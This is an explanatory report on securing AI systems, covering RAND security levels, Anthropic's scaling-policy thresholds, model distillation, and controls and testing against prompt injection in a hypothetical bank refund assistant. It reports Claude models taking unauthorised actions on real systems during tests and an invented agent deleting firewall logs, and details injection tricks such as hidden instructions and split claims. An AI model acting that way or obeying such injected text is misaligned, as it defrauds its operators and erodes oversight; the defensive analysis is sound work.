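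RAND's experts also disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore depends on whose list of measures the assessor accepts. Developers also can't determine from the levels alone which one their model needs.

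RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since extended the scheme to discoveries about how to build better models, with 44 attack routes and five matching levels. Such insights are harder to protect than weights because a person can pass some of them on in a short conversation, which no limit on outgoing data would prevent. By contrast, a thief copying a two-terabyte file of weights at one megabyte per second would need about 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND nevertheless thinks that most leading developers might already follow many of the practices at the lower levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first set of requirements for the highest level, which was out of reach in 2024.

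### What triggers stronger security at Anthropic

Under RAND's levels, developers must decide for themselves when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy on this in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. Anthropic's first version made what the company later described as "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the model's weights.

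Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four thresholds. For each, it separates what the company plans to do itself from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

| A model that could... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
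| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Carry out serious sabotage from a trusted position | Publish its monitoring practices and the level of risk | Internal barriers, code review and monitoring of the AI |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security research; log all critical development work | Roughly SL4, and protection even against the chief executive |

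The most demanding security measures are in the right-hand column, which Anthropic says it can't commit to unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument about pausing research but a less persuasive one about security, because a company can often improve security without stopping work. However, RAND warns that SL4 requires real sacrifices of productivity and convenience.

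Anthropic would consider the last threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely. The company revised this definition twice between April and July 2026 and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Because the threshold depends on such a judgement, the developer has a lot of room to decide when stronger security is due.

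The policy has also narrowed the range of attackers it covers. Anthropic describes the ASL-3 security measures as protection against attackers who don't work for a state. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders, and all insiders under a state's control, from the ASL-3 standard. It reasoned that the weapons threat at that level came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. In its view, the few employees able to steal the weights would add little to the total risk.

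Excluding some insiders follows from ranking threats by their danger to the public. A company that ranked threats by the value of the property at risk would worry about those employees, and RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders. Anthropic's recommendations for the top threshold do include insiders, even the most privileged technical staff. Under the same recommendations, developers who all accept a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights.

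Anthropic's public list of safety goals takes a broader view of security than RAND did, covering sabotage and manipulation of its models as well as theft. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research into defences against the best-equipped attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched the projects and set more detailed goals for them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic says missing such goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. It is easy to check whether a project has started, but starting it doesn't make the weights safer until it produces something.

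### Copying a model through its answers

RAND includes model extraction and distillation among its five AI-specific attack routes. Unlike the other 36 routes on its list, these two let an attacker copy a model without reaching the file that stores it. A developer that sells access to its model is necessarily exposed to them, and isolating the network does not help because customers must be able to query the model. In the 2023 survey of practitioners, about a third of systems were open to this kind of copying.

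At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how many queries a customer can make with one login and watching for suspicious ones. The limit is less effective if the developer can't tell when several accounts belong to the same customer. If each account could send 1,000 queries a day, someone with 100 accounts could send 100,000, and most of the academic extraction attacks in that survey needed no more than that. Those attacks may not show what it takes to copy a large language model, and the copier usually gets an imitation of the model rather than its exact weights, but the developer can't take back answers the model has already given.

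Anthropic has ranked the threat of distillation according to how dangerous the model is. In October 2024 it stopped requiring protection against distillation under ASL-2, its more basic security standard, saying that the models under that standard had not reached potentially harmful capabilities and that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. A rival's cheap copy of a harmless model could still cost the developer a great deal, so a developer can rank distillation low as a safety risk but high as a commercial one.

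Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that leading developers have channels for reporting distillation attacks to a designated government agency. An agency that received reports from several companies could spot one group copying all their models, which no single developer would see in its own records.

### Security failures at developers

Companies with money and expertise can still be hacked. RAND cites Operation Aurora, a campaign in which hackers stole trade secrets from leading American companies, including Google, and which began with fraudulent messages aimed at particular people. The recent incidents at Anthropic are of different kinds, and none involved stolen weights.

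In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were misusing its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which describes Anthropic's August report, a few people at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic contained the model within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

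This case is a borderline example of an attack on an AI system, because the contractors used the models without permission but did not copy them or make them fail. It also shows a limit of ranking threats by the file they target. Someone who wants dangerous answers may get as much from an unguarded key as from the weights, for as long as the key works. Anthropic could cancel the key, which it could not have done with a copy of the weights. It learned of the misuse from a tip, not from its own monitoring.

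The incidents that summer had no human attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a fourth case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed both "a failure of operational security" and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

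These incidents were accidents if an attack is defined as a deliberate human act. They still matter for security rankings because a model that writes code and runs experiments inside a company has some of an employee's access. In its policy, Anthropic now counts AI systems as well as people as possible insiders. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some of its own training for two weeks in August.

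### The training delay of November 2026

The clearest sign of how much Anthropic values better security is that it put off training its next model by at least six weeks without an incident forcing it to. The delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developer intends. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), disclosed the delay, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and he called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

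Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer if its progress by January was not good enough. A separate pause on releasing new models to the public concerned filters against misuse, not theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to other projects, including alignment.

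Delay is itself a control, since nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet. It is also expensive, which makes it better evidence of a company's priorities than a survey answer. But the announcement doesn't separate the time needed for security from the time needed for alignment, and six weeks is short for this kind of work. RAND expected some SL5 measures to take years. Six weeks could be enough to remove stray copies of weights or reduce the number of people with access, but not to redesign a data centre.

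### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare versions of Anthropic's policy to see which attackers the company has dropped from a standard, but outsiders can't see whether the defences work. Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report, which its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve. The *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the security of model weights. An earlier report had about two pages on the subject, and the company had redacted even the title of the appendix next to them.

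Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of the defences would help an attacker. The usual solution is to let an inspector see the details in confidence, but Anthropic's policy only partly provides for this. The policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. The company's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions apply. Since April 2026, one of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has been able to request a review in other cases.

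Any organisation that carries out a review must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It sees nearly everything and may publish its criticisms as long as it protects confidential details. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it has followed the policy, but that review covers procedures, not results. The reviewer could confirm that the company published its reports on time even if nobody had tested the security of the weights by trying to steal them.

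Anthropic has also given some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Johnson names the testing organisations METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. These evaluators may learn things that no published report contains, although access to a company's models does not by itself give them permission to attack its servers. Amodei partly made the case for such access in a September essay, where he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in the company's reports. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cites that sentence as an admission that long reports can still be incomplete.

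The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that the defences work. RAND notes that intrusions by the most capable attackers usually go undiscovered for years, and copying a file leaves the original in place. Anthropic proposes requiring leading developers to publish an outline of their security programmes, test their defences regularly and give a government agency the details on request. The agency could then at least find out which tests a developer had run and what the results were.

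## Which controls organisations adopt to protect AI systems

A developer guarding its weights and a bank guarding its refund budget choose from much the same controls, though they prioritise different ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, sets out many of these controls for agents, systems in which a language model can act through other software. The bank's assistant is an agent because it can pay refunds. The guidance recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so it would probably advise against this one.

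### Inventory, suppliers and training data

An inventory lists the AI systems an organisation runs, the data each can reach and the accounts each uses. It doesn't stop attacks by itself, but an organisation can't restrict or switch off a system it doesn't know about. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the list with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or digital key that isn't on it. Refusing access prevents forgotten or hostile agents from logging in.

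Inventories mostly fail by going out of date. If a bank registers its AI assistant in January and connects it to the refund system in March, the register will describe a program that only answers questions until someone updates it. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports a survey of 113 CISOs by IANS, which sells advice to security leaders, and the recruitment firm Artico Search. In the survey, 60% of organisations kept a register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically checked their AI inventory.

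Supplier checks address tampering with models and software. The organisation confirms where each component comes from, approves particular versions and blocks the rest. An installer limited to PyTorch's own source would not have installed the fake torchtriton package. Agents make these checks harder because some of them choose their own tools from written descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that they pick persuasively described tools more often, which gives attackers a reason to write persuasive descriptions for malicious tools.

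A check at purchase doesn't cover a supplier that an attacker compromises later, and buyers can ignore what they find. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the UK's technology ministry, quotes someone at a medium-sized retail or wholesale business who pointed out that new customer-records software lacked multi-factor login. The business adopted the software anyway. Of the 2,112 businesses surveyed, 15% had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large ones.

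Checks on training data protect against poisoning. A developer records where its data came from, limits who can change it and looks for odd records before training. These measures are weakest when outsiders write the data, as with the bank's old customer e-mails. A bank that rents its model can't make these checks and has to rely on the developer's word.

### Limits on access and on what an agent may do

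Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. It works however the attacker got in. For example, if an AI assistant's account has no permission to make payments, hidden instructions can't make it send money.

The tools a model can use matter a great deal for prompt injection because the model is easy to mislead. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to judge the possible damage by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. For example, a bank customer who cannot pay herself 900 euros can persuade an assistant that is able to make the payment. Engineers call this pattern a confused deputy.

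Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes two hypothetical cases in which access limits fail. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts for convenience. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can alter contracts and approve payments. In the other, a customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts up. An attacker compromises its scheduling software, uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request would have kept the attacker out of the accounts, and separating the agents would have prevented the move to billing and refunds.

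Organisations also loosen their limits on agents over time, because each new permission makes an agent more useful. Security Point Break (2026) describes a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals in which nearly three-quarters said agents often get more access than they need. Only 22% said their organisations applied access rules very consistently to agents.

An organisation can limit amounts as well as permissions. The bank could cap refunds per customer per month, since a cap on each refund does not prevent a customer from collecting many small ones. Someone with many accounts can get around the monthly cap, just as they can get around a developer's limit on queries.

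### Filters and human approval

An input filter removes or blocks hostile text before the model reads it. The bank's filter strips out invisible text, so it would have deleted the customer's instructions, but it would have missed a visible statement that a supervisor had already approved the claim. More elaborate filters use a second model to judge a message's purpose, but an attacker can reword the message until it passes. The Australian Signals Directorate says only that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. The NCSC tells risk owners that prompt injection will remain a residual risk whatever product they buy.

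Output filters check what a model is about to send or do. Many companies already have data-loss software that searches outgoing messages for patterns such as card numbers, but a language model's output can reveal a secret without containing such a pattern. For example, a message telling a stranger that a customer spends half her salary on gambling would contain no account number to match. Netskope (2026), a security vendor, reports that only 8% of the organisations it surveyed had controls that assess meaning regardless of wording. A refund is easier to check, because a simple rule can compare the amount, such as 900 euros, with the disputed card fee.

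Human approval means that a person must agree before the system does something costly or hard to undo. Software outside the model has to enforce this rule. The hidden text included an instruction that no clerk needed to see the message, and an assistant that controlled when to involve a clerk might have followed it. If the payment system refuses any refund above 200 euros without a clerk's approval, the e-mail cannot override that limit.

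The clerk can still miss the false claim, because an assistant that has accepted it may present it as "approved by supervisor" and the clerk may not open the original e-mail. Someone who approves hundreds of refunds a day may also stop reading them. Many organisations don't have even this check. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which over half said their AI could act on its own and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control.

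### Logs, monitoring and a way to stop

A useful log records what an agent read, which tools it used and what happened. Monitoring software or staff then check the log for unusual behaviour. This monitoring is the main defence against slow attacks such as extraction, where each query looks harmless. The log also lets an investigator connect the bank's payment to the hidden text, provided it kept the full e-mail and not only the amount.

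Agents' logs are hard to interpret because a hijacked agent uses its own valid account. The refund would appear as a normal payment by the bank's assistant. In the survey described by Security Point Break, 68% of respondents could not very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. An agent with too much access can also destroy the evidence. In another invented case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The guidance therefore recommends denying agents write access to logs and referring any request to delete logs to a human.

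The last control is a way to stop a running system. An operator revokes the agent's keys, ends its sessions, isolates it from other software and restores an earlier version. The value of this control depends on how soon somebody notices the attack. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response took an average of 15 hours in a survey of 600 CISOs by Trellix, a security vendor. If an attacker obtained a 190-euro refund from the bank every ten minutes for 15 hours, the bank would lose 17,100 euros.

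Stopping an agent also fails if the operator closes the chat window but leaves the agent's access keys working. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that access can remain after an organisation retires an agent. Stopping the system is also too late to help a developer whose model weights have already been copied.

### What the controls would have done to the refund

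The table assumes that each control was the only one in place.

| Control | Effect on the 900-euro refund | How the customer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | None directly, but shows the bank that its assistant can pay refunds | Not applicable |
| Checks on suppliers and training data | None, because other models have the same weakness | Not applicable |
| Permission only to draft replies | Prevents the payment | Deceive a clerk instead |
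| Cap of 200 euros per customer per month | Reduces the loss to 200 euros at most | Use several accounts |
| Filter for invisible text | Stops this e-mail | Write the instructions visibly |
| Clerk's approval above 200 euros | Probably stops it | Make five claims of 190 euros |
| Logs and monitoring | Too late for the first payment, but may reveal later ones | Wait between claims |
| A way to stop the assistant | Limits later payments | Act before anyone notices |

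Limits on permissions and amounts work even when nobody recognises the attack, but they remove some of the convenience the bank bought the assistant for. A filter leaves the assistant's permissions unchanged, so the head of customer service may accept it more readily.

### How many organisations have adopted them

The most quoted adoption figures come from a March 2026 survey of 302 security leaders by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells advice on security, and GLG, which connects companies with experts. BCG says in its article that only 41% of respondents had formal AI governance and 23% monitored or logged their agents. The slides in BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) show that only 70 people answered this question. BCG doesn't explain in either place why the other 232 are missing.

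The 16% who detected prompt injection are about 11 of the 70 people. Even if the 70 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 26%. The IANS survey, which had more respondents for these questions, found similar results.

| Type of control | BCG and GLG, 70 respondents | IANS and Artico Search, 113 CISOs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Formal governance processes: 41% | Separate AI policy: 66% |
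| Records | Monitoring and logging of agents: 23% | Logging and monitoring of prompts: 31% |
| Input filters | Detection of prompt injection: 16% | Detection of and defences against it: 19% |
| Limits or output filters | Guardrails for agents' actions: 17% | Output filters or response guardrails: 15% |
| Agents' accounts | Governance of non-human identities: 13% | Inventory of non-human identities: 21% |

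The figures in each row are only roughly comparable. A company can write a policy without setting up a process to enforce it, which may explain part of the gap in the first row. "Non-human identities" also include ordinary software accounts unrelated to AI. Still, both surveys found far more organisations with rules than with filters. A policy needs no change to a running system, and a manager can adapt one from another organisation.

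A further 37% of the BCG respondents were piloting the monitoring of agents, 34% guardrails for agents' actions and 27% the detection of prompt injection. Pilots don't always lead to a working control, so these figures are better evidence of what organisations intend to do than of how well they are protected.

CISOs mostly work for larger organisations, whereas DSIT, a survey funded by the British government, covers businesses of every size. Among businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans. Even basic practices would count towards the 24%, such as telling staff not to paste customer details into a chatbot. But these figures also include businesses not yet using AI, so the share with security practices could be higher among businesses already using it.

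### The AI Defense Matrix and the AI Security Decisions Report

A company can have several controls and still leave part of its AI unprotected. To find such gaps, the security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu created the AI Defense Matrix. Its rows are eight types of AI asset, and its columns are six kinds of work from NIST's cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* defines the asset types, most of which have a counterpart at the bank.

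| Asset type | What it covers | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| AI-workload platforms | Systems that train or run models, and the databases they search | The database of customer-service documents |
| AI coding and orchestration tools | Tools that write code or connect models to other software | The software linking the assistant to refunds |
| AI-generated code | Programs that AI has written | A script a clerk made with a chatbot |
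| AI traffic | Connections that carry prompts, tool requests and model downloads | The link to the developer's servers |
| AI model | Weights, and models rented from others | The rented model |
| Training data | Data for training and retraining | Old e-mails, if the bank retrains |
| Runtime AI data | Prompts, retrieved documents and stored memory | The customer's e-mail |
| AI agent identities | Agents' accounts, keys and permissions | The account that pays refunds |

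Zeltser and Yu then asked security professionals how they protected these assets, and more than 300 completed the survey. Zeltser (2026) says in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that respondents most often relied on general security tools and processes they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came second, controls built in-house third, and products made specifically for AI security last.

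The survey also asked about dedicated controls, meaning controls set up for one type of asset. The orchestration layer, runtime data and agent identities, which agents need in order to work, were the least likely to have them. All three were involved in the bank's loss. The e-mail was runtime data, the orchestration software turned the model's answer into a payment request, and the assistant's account had permission to pay. Respondents also named runtime data and agent identities most often as their biggest worries, so many of them apparently knew about the lack of dedicated controls.

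An asset without a dedicated control may still be protected. The bank's refund cap would belong to its payment system and might not count as an AI control, although it would limit the loss better than most filters. The grid's design also affects how serious the gap looks. An asset gets its own row only if Zeltser and Yu think it needs defences beyond ordinary security, so every empty row looks like a failure. When Zeltser invited people to take part, he wrote that he and Yu were not certain they had grouped the assets correctly.

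AI-generated code was the asset respondents most often reported having. Fewer than half of the organisations that had it had a dedicated control for it, but almost nobody named it as a main worry. Their usual code-checking tools may be good enough, since the same flaws can occur in code written by people or by AI. However, Zeltser is concerned that employees outside engineering now produce code that never passes through those tools.

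The CISO or central security leadership had primary responsibility for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared responsibility with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was responsible. That last group was about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as respondents whose CISO was accountable.

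Zeltser takes this to mean that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. That is plausible, but one in eight of 300 is fewer than 40 people, and an organisation with little AI might reasonably have neither an owner nor a control. The order would matter at the bank, because the security team can buy a filter on its own budget but needs somebody with authority over customer service to agree to remove the assistant's power to make payments.

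### What predicts adoption, and what BCG's link means

An organisation's size is probably the best predictor of which controls it adopts. DSIT found that medium and large businesses were more likely than average to have each of the ordinary technical controls it asked about. For example, 90% of large businesses had two-factor login, compared with 47% of all businesses. Experience may matter too. In a 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, those who had met threats before, expected to become targets or had more mature AI reported more defences.

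BCG argues that controls are "well-correlated to better cybersecurity". It compared 18 respondents who had at least seven active controls with 26 who had three or fewer. Across three threats, 18% to 29% of the group with more controls reported a significant impact, compared with 30% to 46% of the group with fewer.

With groups this small, a gap of up to about 29 percentage points could easily be chance, and the lowest figure for the first group is only 28 points from the highest for the second. "Active" must also include pilots, because the percentages for controls in use add up to only about two per respondent. If 18 people had at least seven controls in use and the other 26 outside the low group had at least four, the average would be above three even if everyone in the low group had none.

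The choice of threats weakens the argument further. Two of the three, leaks to AI tools and staff use of unapproved AI, need no attacker. The third is the exploitation of vulnerabilities, which BCG calls "AI-assisted" on other slides, so it may mean AI-enabled attacks on ordinary software. Logging the bank's assistant would not stop a criminal from using AI to break into the bank's website. If organisations with more AI controls suffer less from such break-ins, the more likely reason is that they are better at security in general.

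Fewer incidents could also lead to more controls. BCG asked about incidents over the past 12 months but about controls at the time of the survey, so some controls may have been introduced too late to prevent incidents in that period. A security team that spent the year dealing with a serious leak may have had no time to introduce seven controls, while a team with a quieter year could have done so. BCG would then find fewer incidents at organisations with more controls, even if the controls had no effect.

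Two other effects would hide a real benefit from controls. Organisations often buy controls after an attack, as the 2022 finding suggests, so those with controls would tend to have had more incidents. Better monitoring also reveals incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed. BCG's comparison can't separate these effects. Following the same organisations for several years would at least show whether the controls or the incidents came first.

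A Cloud Security Alliance survey page links mature AI governance to higher confidence and more staff training, while IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that having more controls does not separate confident CISOs from anxious ones. Neither finding shows whether anyone prevented an attack, so confidence cannot replace evidence that controls work.

### Existing security or controls made for AI

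The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to handle AI within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks and face many of the same threats. A stolen login, for example, can give an attacker access to an AI assistant just as it can to a payroll system. Many of the 32 incidents that Grosse and colleagues collected support this approach, because they involved neglect of established good practice.

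Cost is another reason. The bank's staff already know how to run its login system and payment limits, and each new product gives them more to maintain. BCG found that most security leaders had already reduced their number of vendors in 18 of 24 product categories. Jake Williams, an adviser at IANS, thinks the market is changing so quickly that the right AI security tool in 18 months will probably be unlike anything on sale today. A bank that signs a three-year contract for a filter could therefore spend the second half of it with the wrong tool.

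The case for dedicated controls rests on attacks that older tools were not designed to detect. Virus scanners look for malicious code, but the customer's e-mail contained only sentences. Data-loss software looks for patterns in text, which a model can remove by paraphrasing. Monitoring tools look for strangers using an account, so they can miss a hijacked assistant using its own. The Australian Signals Directorate concedes that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and it recommends filters for prompt injection.

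AI security controls overlap with conventional ones more than the product labels suggest. For agent identities, *AI Defense Matrix* (Zeltser and Yu, 2026) lists an inventory, short-lived credentials and a way to revoke them, all of which security teams already use for other accounts. Security MEA's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Release New AI Security Companion Guides* describes guidance that also covers secure access to tools and managing non-human identities. Organisations must apply the controls more often for agents, because an agent can make as many requests in a minute as a clerk makes in a day.

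Products also can't fill every gap. In his catalogue of AI security products, Zeltser found many for the stages up to detecting attacks but far fewer for response and recovery, which depend more on people. The bank could buy a tool to detect attacks on its assistant, but it would still need someone on duty with the authority to switch the assistant off, and clerks to answer the e-mail afterwards.

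The bank should start with its existing controls. A refund cap and an approval rule in the payment system limit the loss from attacks nobody has anticipated, and the bank probably owns the software for both. A dedicated filter is worth considering for the remaining risk if its price reflects how much it actually stops. A developer that sells access to its model has a stronger case for starting with dedicated tools, because extraction looks like ordinary use by paying customers and only an analysis of the queries is likely to reveal it.

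If controls cannot reduce the risk enough, even in combination, the organisation can decide not to use a language model for the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that an NCSC specialist gave the same advice for systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable. The bank could let the assistant write the reply and have a clerk handle the refund.

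## How the controls are tested, and how many organisations have done so

The bank rates the residual risk of its assistant as "low" in its register because of a filter and an approval rule, but the field for the last control test still reads "None". The bank could fill in that field after reviewing the design of the controls, confirming that they are switched on, attacking the assistant, or rehearsing what staff would do during an attack. These are different activities, but surveys use "testing" or "assessment" for all of them, which helps explain why published testing rates range from 14% to 64%.

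### Four activities called testing

A design review is done on paper and can find the gap in the refund rule that allows five claims of 190 euros. A configuration check is quicker, because an engineer only has to confirm that the filter is running and that the payment system enforces the limit. Testers have to attack the system to find out whether hidden instructions can still trigger a payment. A rehearsal shows who notices the problem, who has the authority to switch the assistant off, and how long that takes.

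| Activity | What it might find at the bank | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Small claims avoid the clerk | A filter that someone has switched off |
| Configuration check | The filter stopped running after a software update | Visible instructions, which the filter leaves in place |
| Attack on the assistant | A visible false claim obtains a refund | Whether staff would notice and respond |
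| Rehearsal | Nobody on the night shift can revoke the assistant's keys | Whether the filter works |

SRLabs, a firm that sells security tests, has examined a number of AI deployments. Its *AI Security* reports that the easiest way into them was something ordinary, such as an account with too many permissions or a debugging page that someone had left on. The firm's testers therefore check configuration and identity before they attack the model.

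The same page lists three conditions that prompt injection needs to cause damage: access to private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. The list fits EchoLeak well, but not the bank's refund, where untrusted content and permission to pay were enough. A tester who checked only for these three conditions could miss the weakness in the bank's assistant.

Rehearsals matter because having a plan doesn't mean an organisation can carry it out. Digital IT News' *2026 CISO Survey* reports the results of a survey of more than 600 senior security decision-makers by Sygnia, which sells help with incident response. Almost all (99%) had a formal response plan, but 73% said their organisation would not be fully ready to carry it out if a significant attack came the next day. Sygnia asked about cyberattacks in general. The bank has probably practised less for a hijacked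 assistant than for ransomware. It could test its readiness by sending a stream of fake refunds through a test account at an unannounced hour and timing how long the assistant's keys stay valid.

### A full test of the bank's filter

The tester needs a goal that can be clearly verified. "Make the payment system accept a refund that the bank does not owe" is a good goal because an engineer can check the payment log. "Make the assistant misbehave" is too vague, because a rude reply would count. The bank should also choose a pass mark before the test. With the invented loss figures in this example, a filter that costs $250,000 a year pays for itself only if it stops more than 62.5% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

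The tester works on a copy of the assistant, with made-up customers and a payment system that moves no money. The copy must have the same instructions, tools and permissions as the real assistant, or the tester will be testing a different system. The tester also has to seal the copy off from the internet, as Anthropic's incidents during cybersecurity tests showed.

Next the tester collects attacks. A filter built to remove white text would score too well if tested on white text alone, so the set should also include tiny letters, instructions inside an attachment or a picture, other languages, and a plainly visible statement that a supervisor has approved the claim. It should also include genuine complaints, because a filter that blocked every e-mail would stop every attack but leave the bank unable to serve its customers.

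Suppose the tester writes 100 hostile e-mails and sends them first with the filter off. Forty produce a payment. With the filter on, four of those 40 still do, so the filter has stopped 90% of the working attacks. The run without the filter matters because the other 60 e-mails failed even with the filter off, and a supplier that counted them could advertise that 96% of attacks failed.

With 40 working e-mails, the filter's true success rate is plausibly between 77% and 96%, well above the pass mark. If the tester had found only ten working e-mails and one had got through, the result would also be 90%, but the plausible range would be 60% to 98%, so the bank could not be confident that the filter was worth its price.

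A language model can respond differently to the same e-mail on different occasions, so the tester has to send each one several times. An e-mail that worked once by luck may fail the next time even with no filter, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the filter stopped it. The tester can avoid this mistake by repeating the runs with the filter off as well as on and comparing the success rates.

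The tester then leaves the list and writes new e-mails that exploit whatever the filter missed in the four successful ones. If the filter looks for white letters, the tester tries pale grey. If it removes all text that a person can't see, the tester writes visible sentences that sound like a note from a colleague. The bank might allow five days for this and record every attempt, since the number of failures before the first success indicates how much work an attacker would need.

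The clerk's approval needs a separate test. Once the head of customer service agrees, the tester adds false claims to the queue and counts how many the clerks approve. The clerks shouldn't know the date of the test, because they would read more carefully than usual.

The record should include the versions of the model and the filter, the attacks, the number of attempts and successes, and the time the tester spent. The engineers then fix what failed, and the tester runs the whole set again, because a change that stops one attack can let another through. Keeping some attacks secret from the engineers and the supplier helps, because they may otherwise adjust the filter to those exact e-mails and leave it just as weak against similar ones.

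A test result may also no longer hold once the system changes. TELUS Digital's *GenAI safety (GAS) model benchmark* (2026), from a vendor, covers 34 models that the company set up as production-style assistants and attacked more than 620,000 times. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 1.3% to 92.9%, depending on the model. These models came from ten providers, and two successive versions of one model may differ much less. But the bank can't know how much its own rented model's results have changed until it repeats the test.

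### How many trials a test needs

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p if it would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value of p close to 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 failed attacks with no successes, the bank can rule out a success rate above about 10%, and after 300, a rate above about 1%.

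| Success rate per try | Failures in a row needed to rule it out | Chance that 100 tries succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

The last column shows why a bank would want to go as low as 1%. If each e-mail has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Sending 100 e-mails costs almost nothing, whereas a burglar would be caught long before the hundredth attempt.

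A single successful attack makes the test longer. If one of 300 attacks gets through, the bank can rule out only success rates above about 1.6%. To rule out rates above 1%, it would need roughly 475 trials with no more than one success. Software can send that many e-mails in an afternoon, so the number of trials is rarely the obstacle when testing an assistant that reads text. Testing the clerks is harder, because they would have to process 300 false claims on top of their work.

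The same rule applies to the genuine complaints. If the filter lets through all 300 of them, it probably blocks fewer than 1% of honest customers.

### Attackers who learn

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the attacks in the test resemble later ones. None of these assumptions holds if the attacker adapts.

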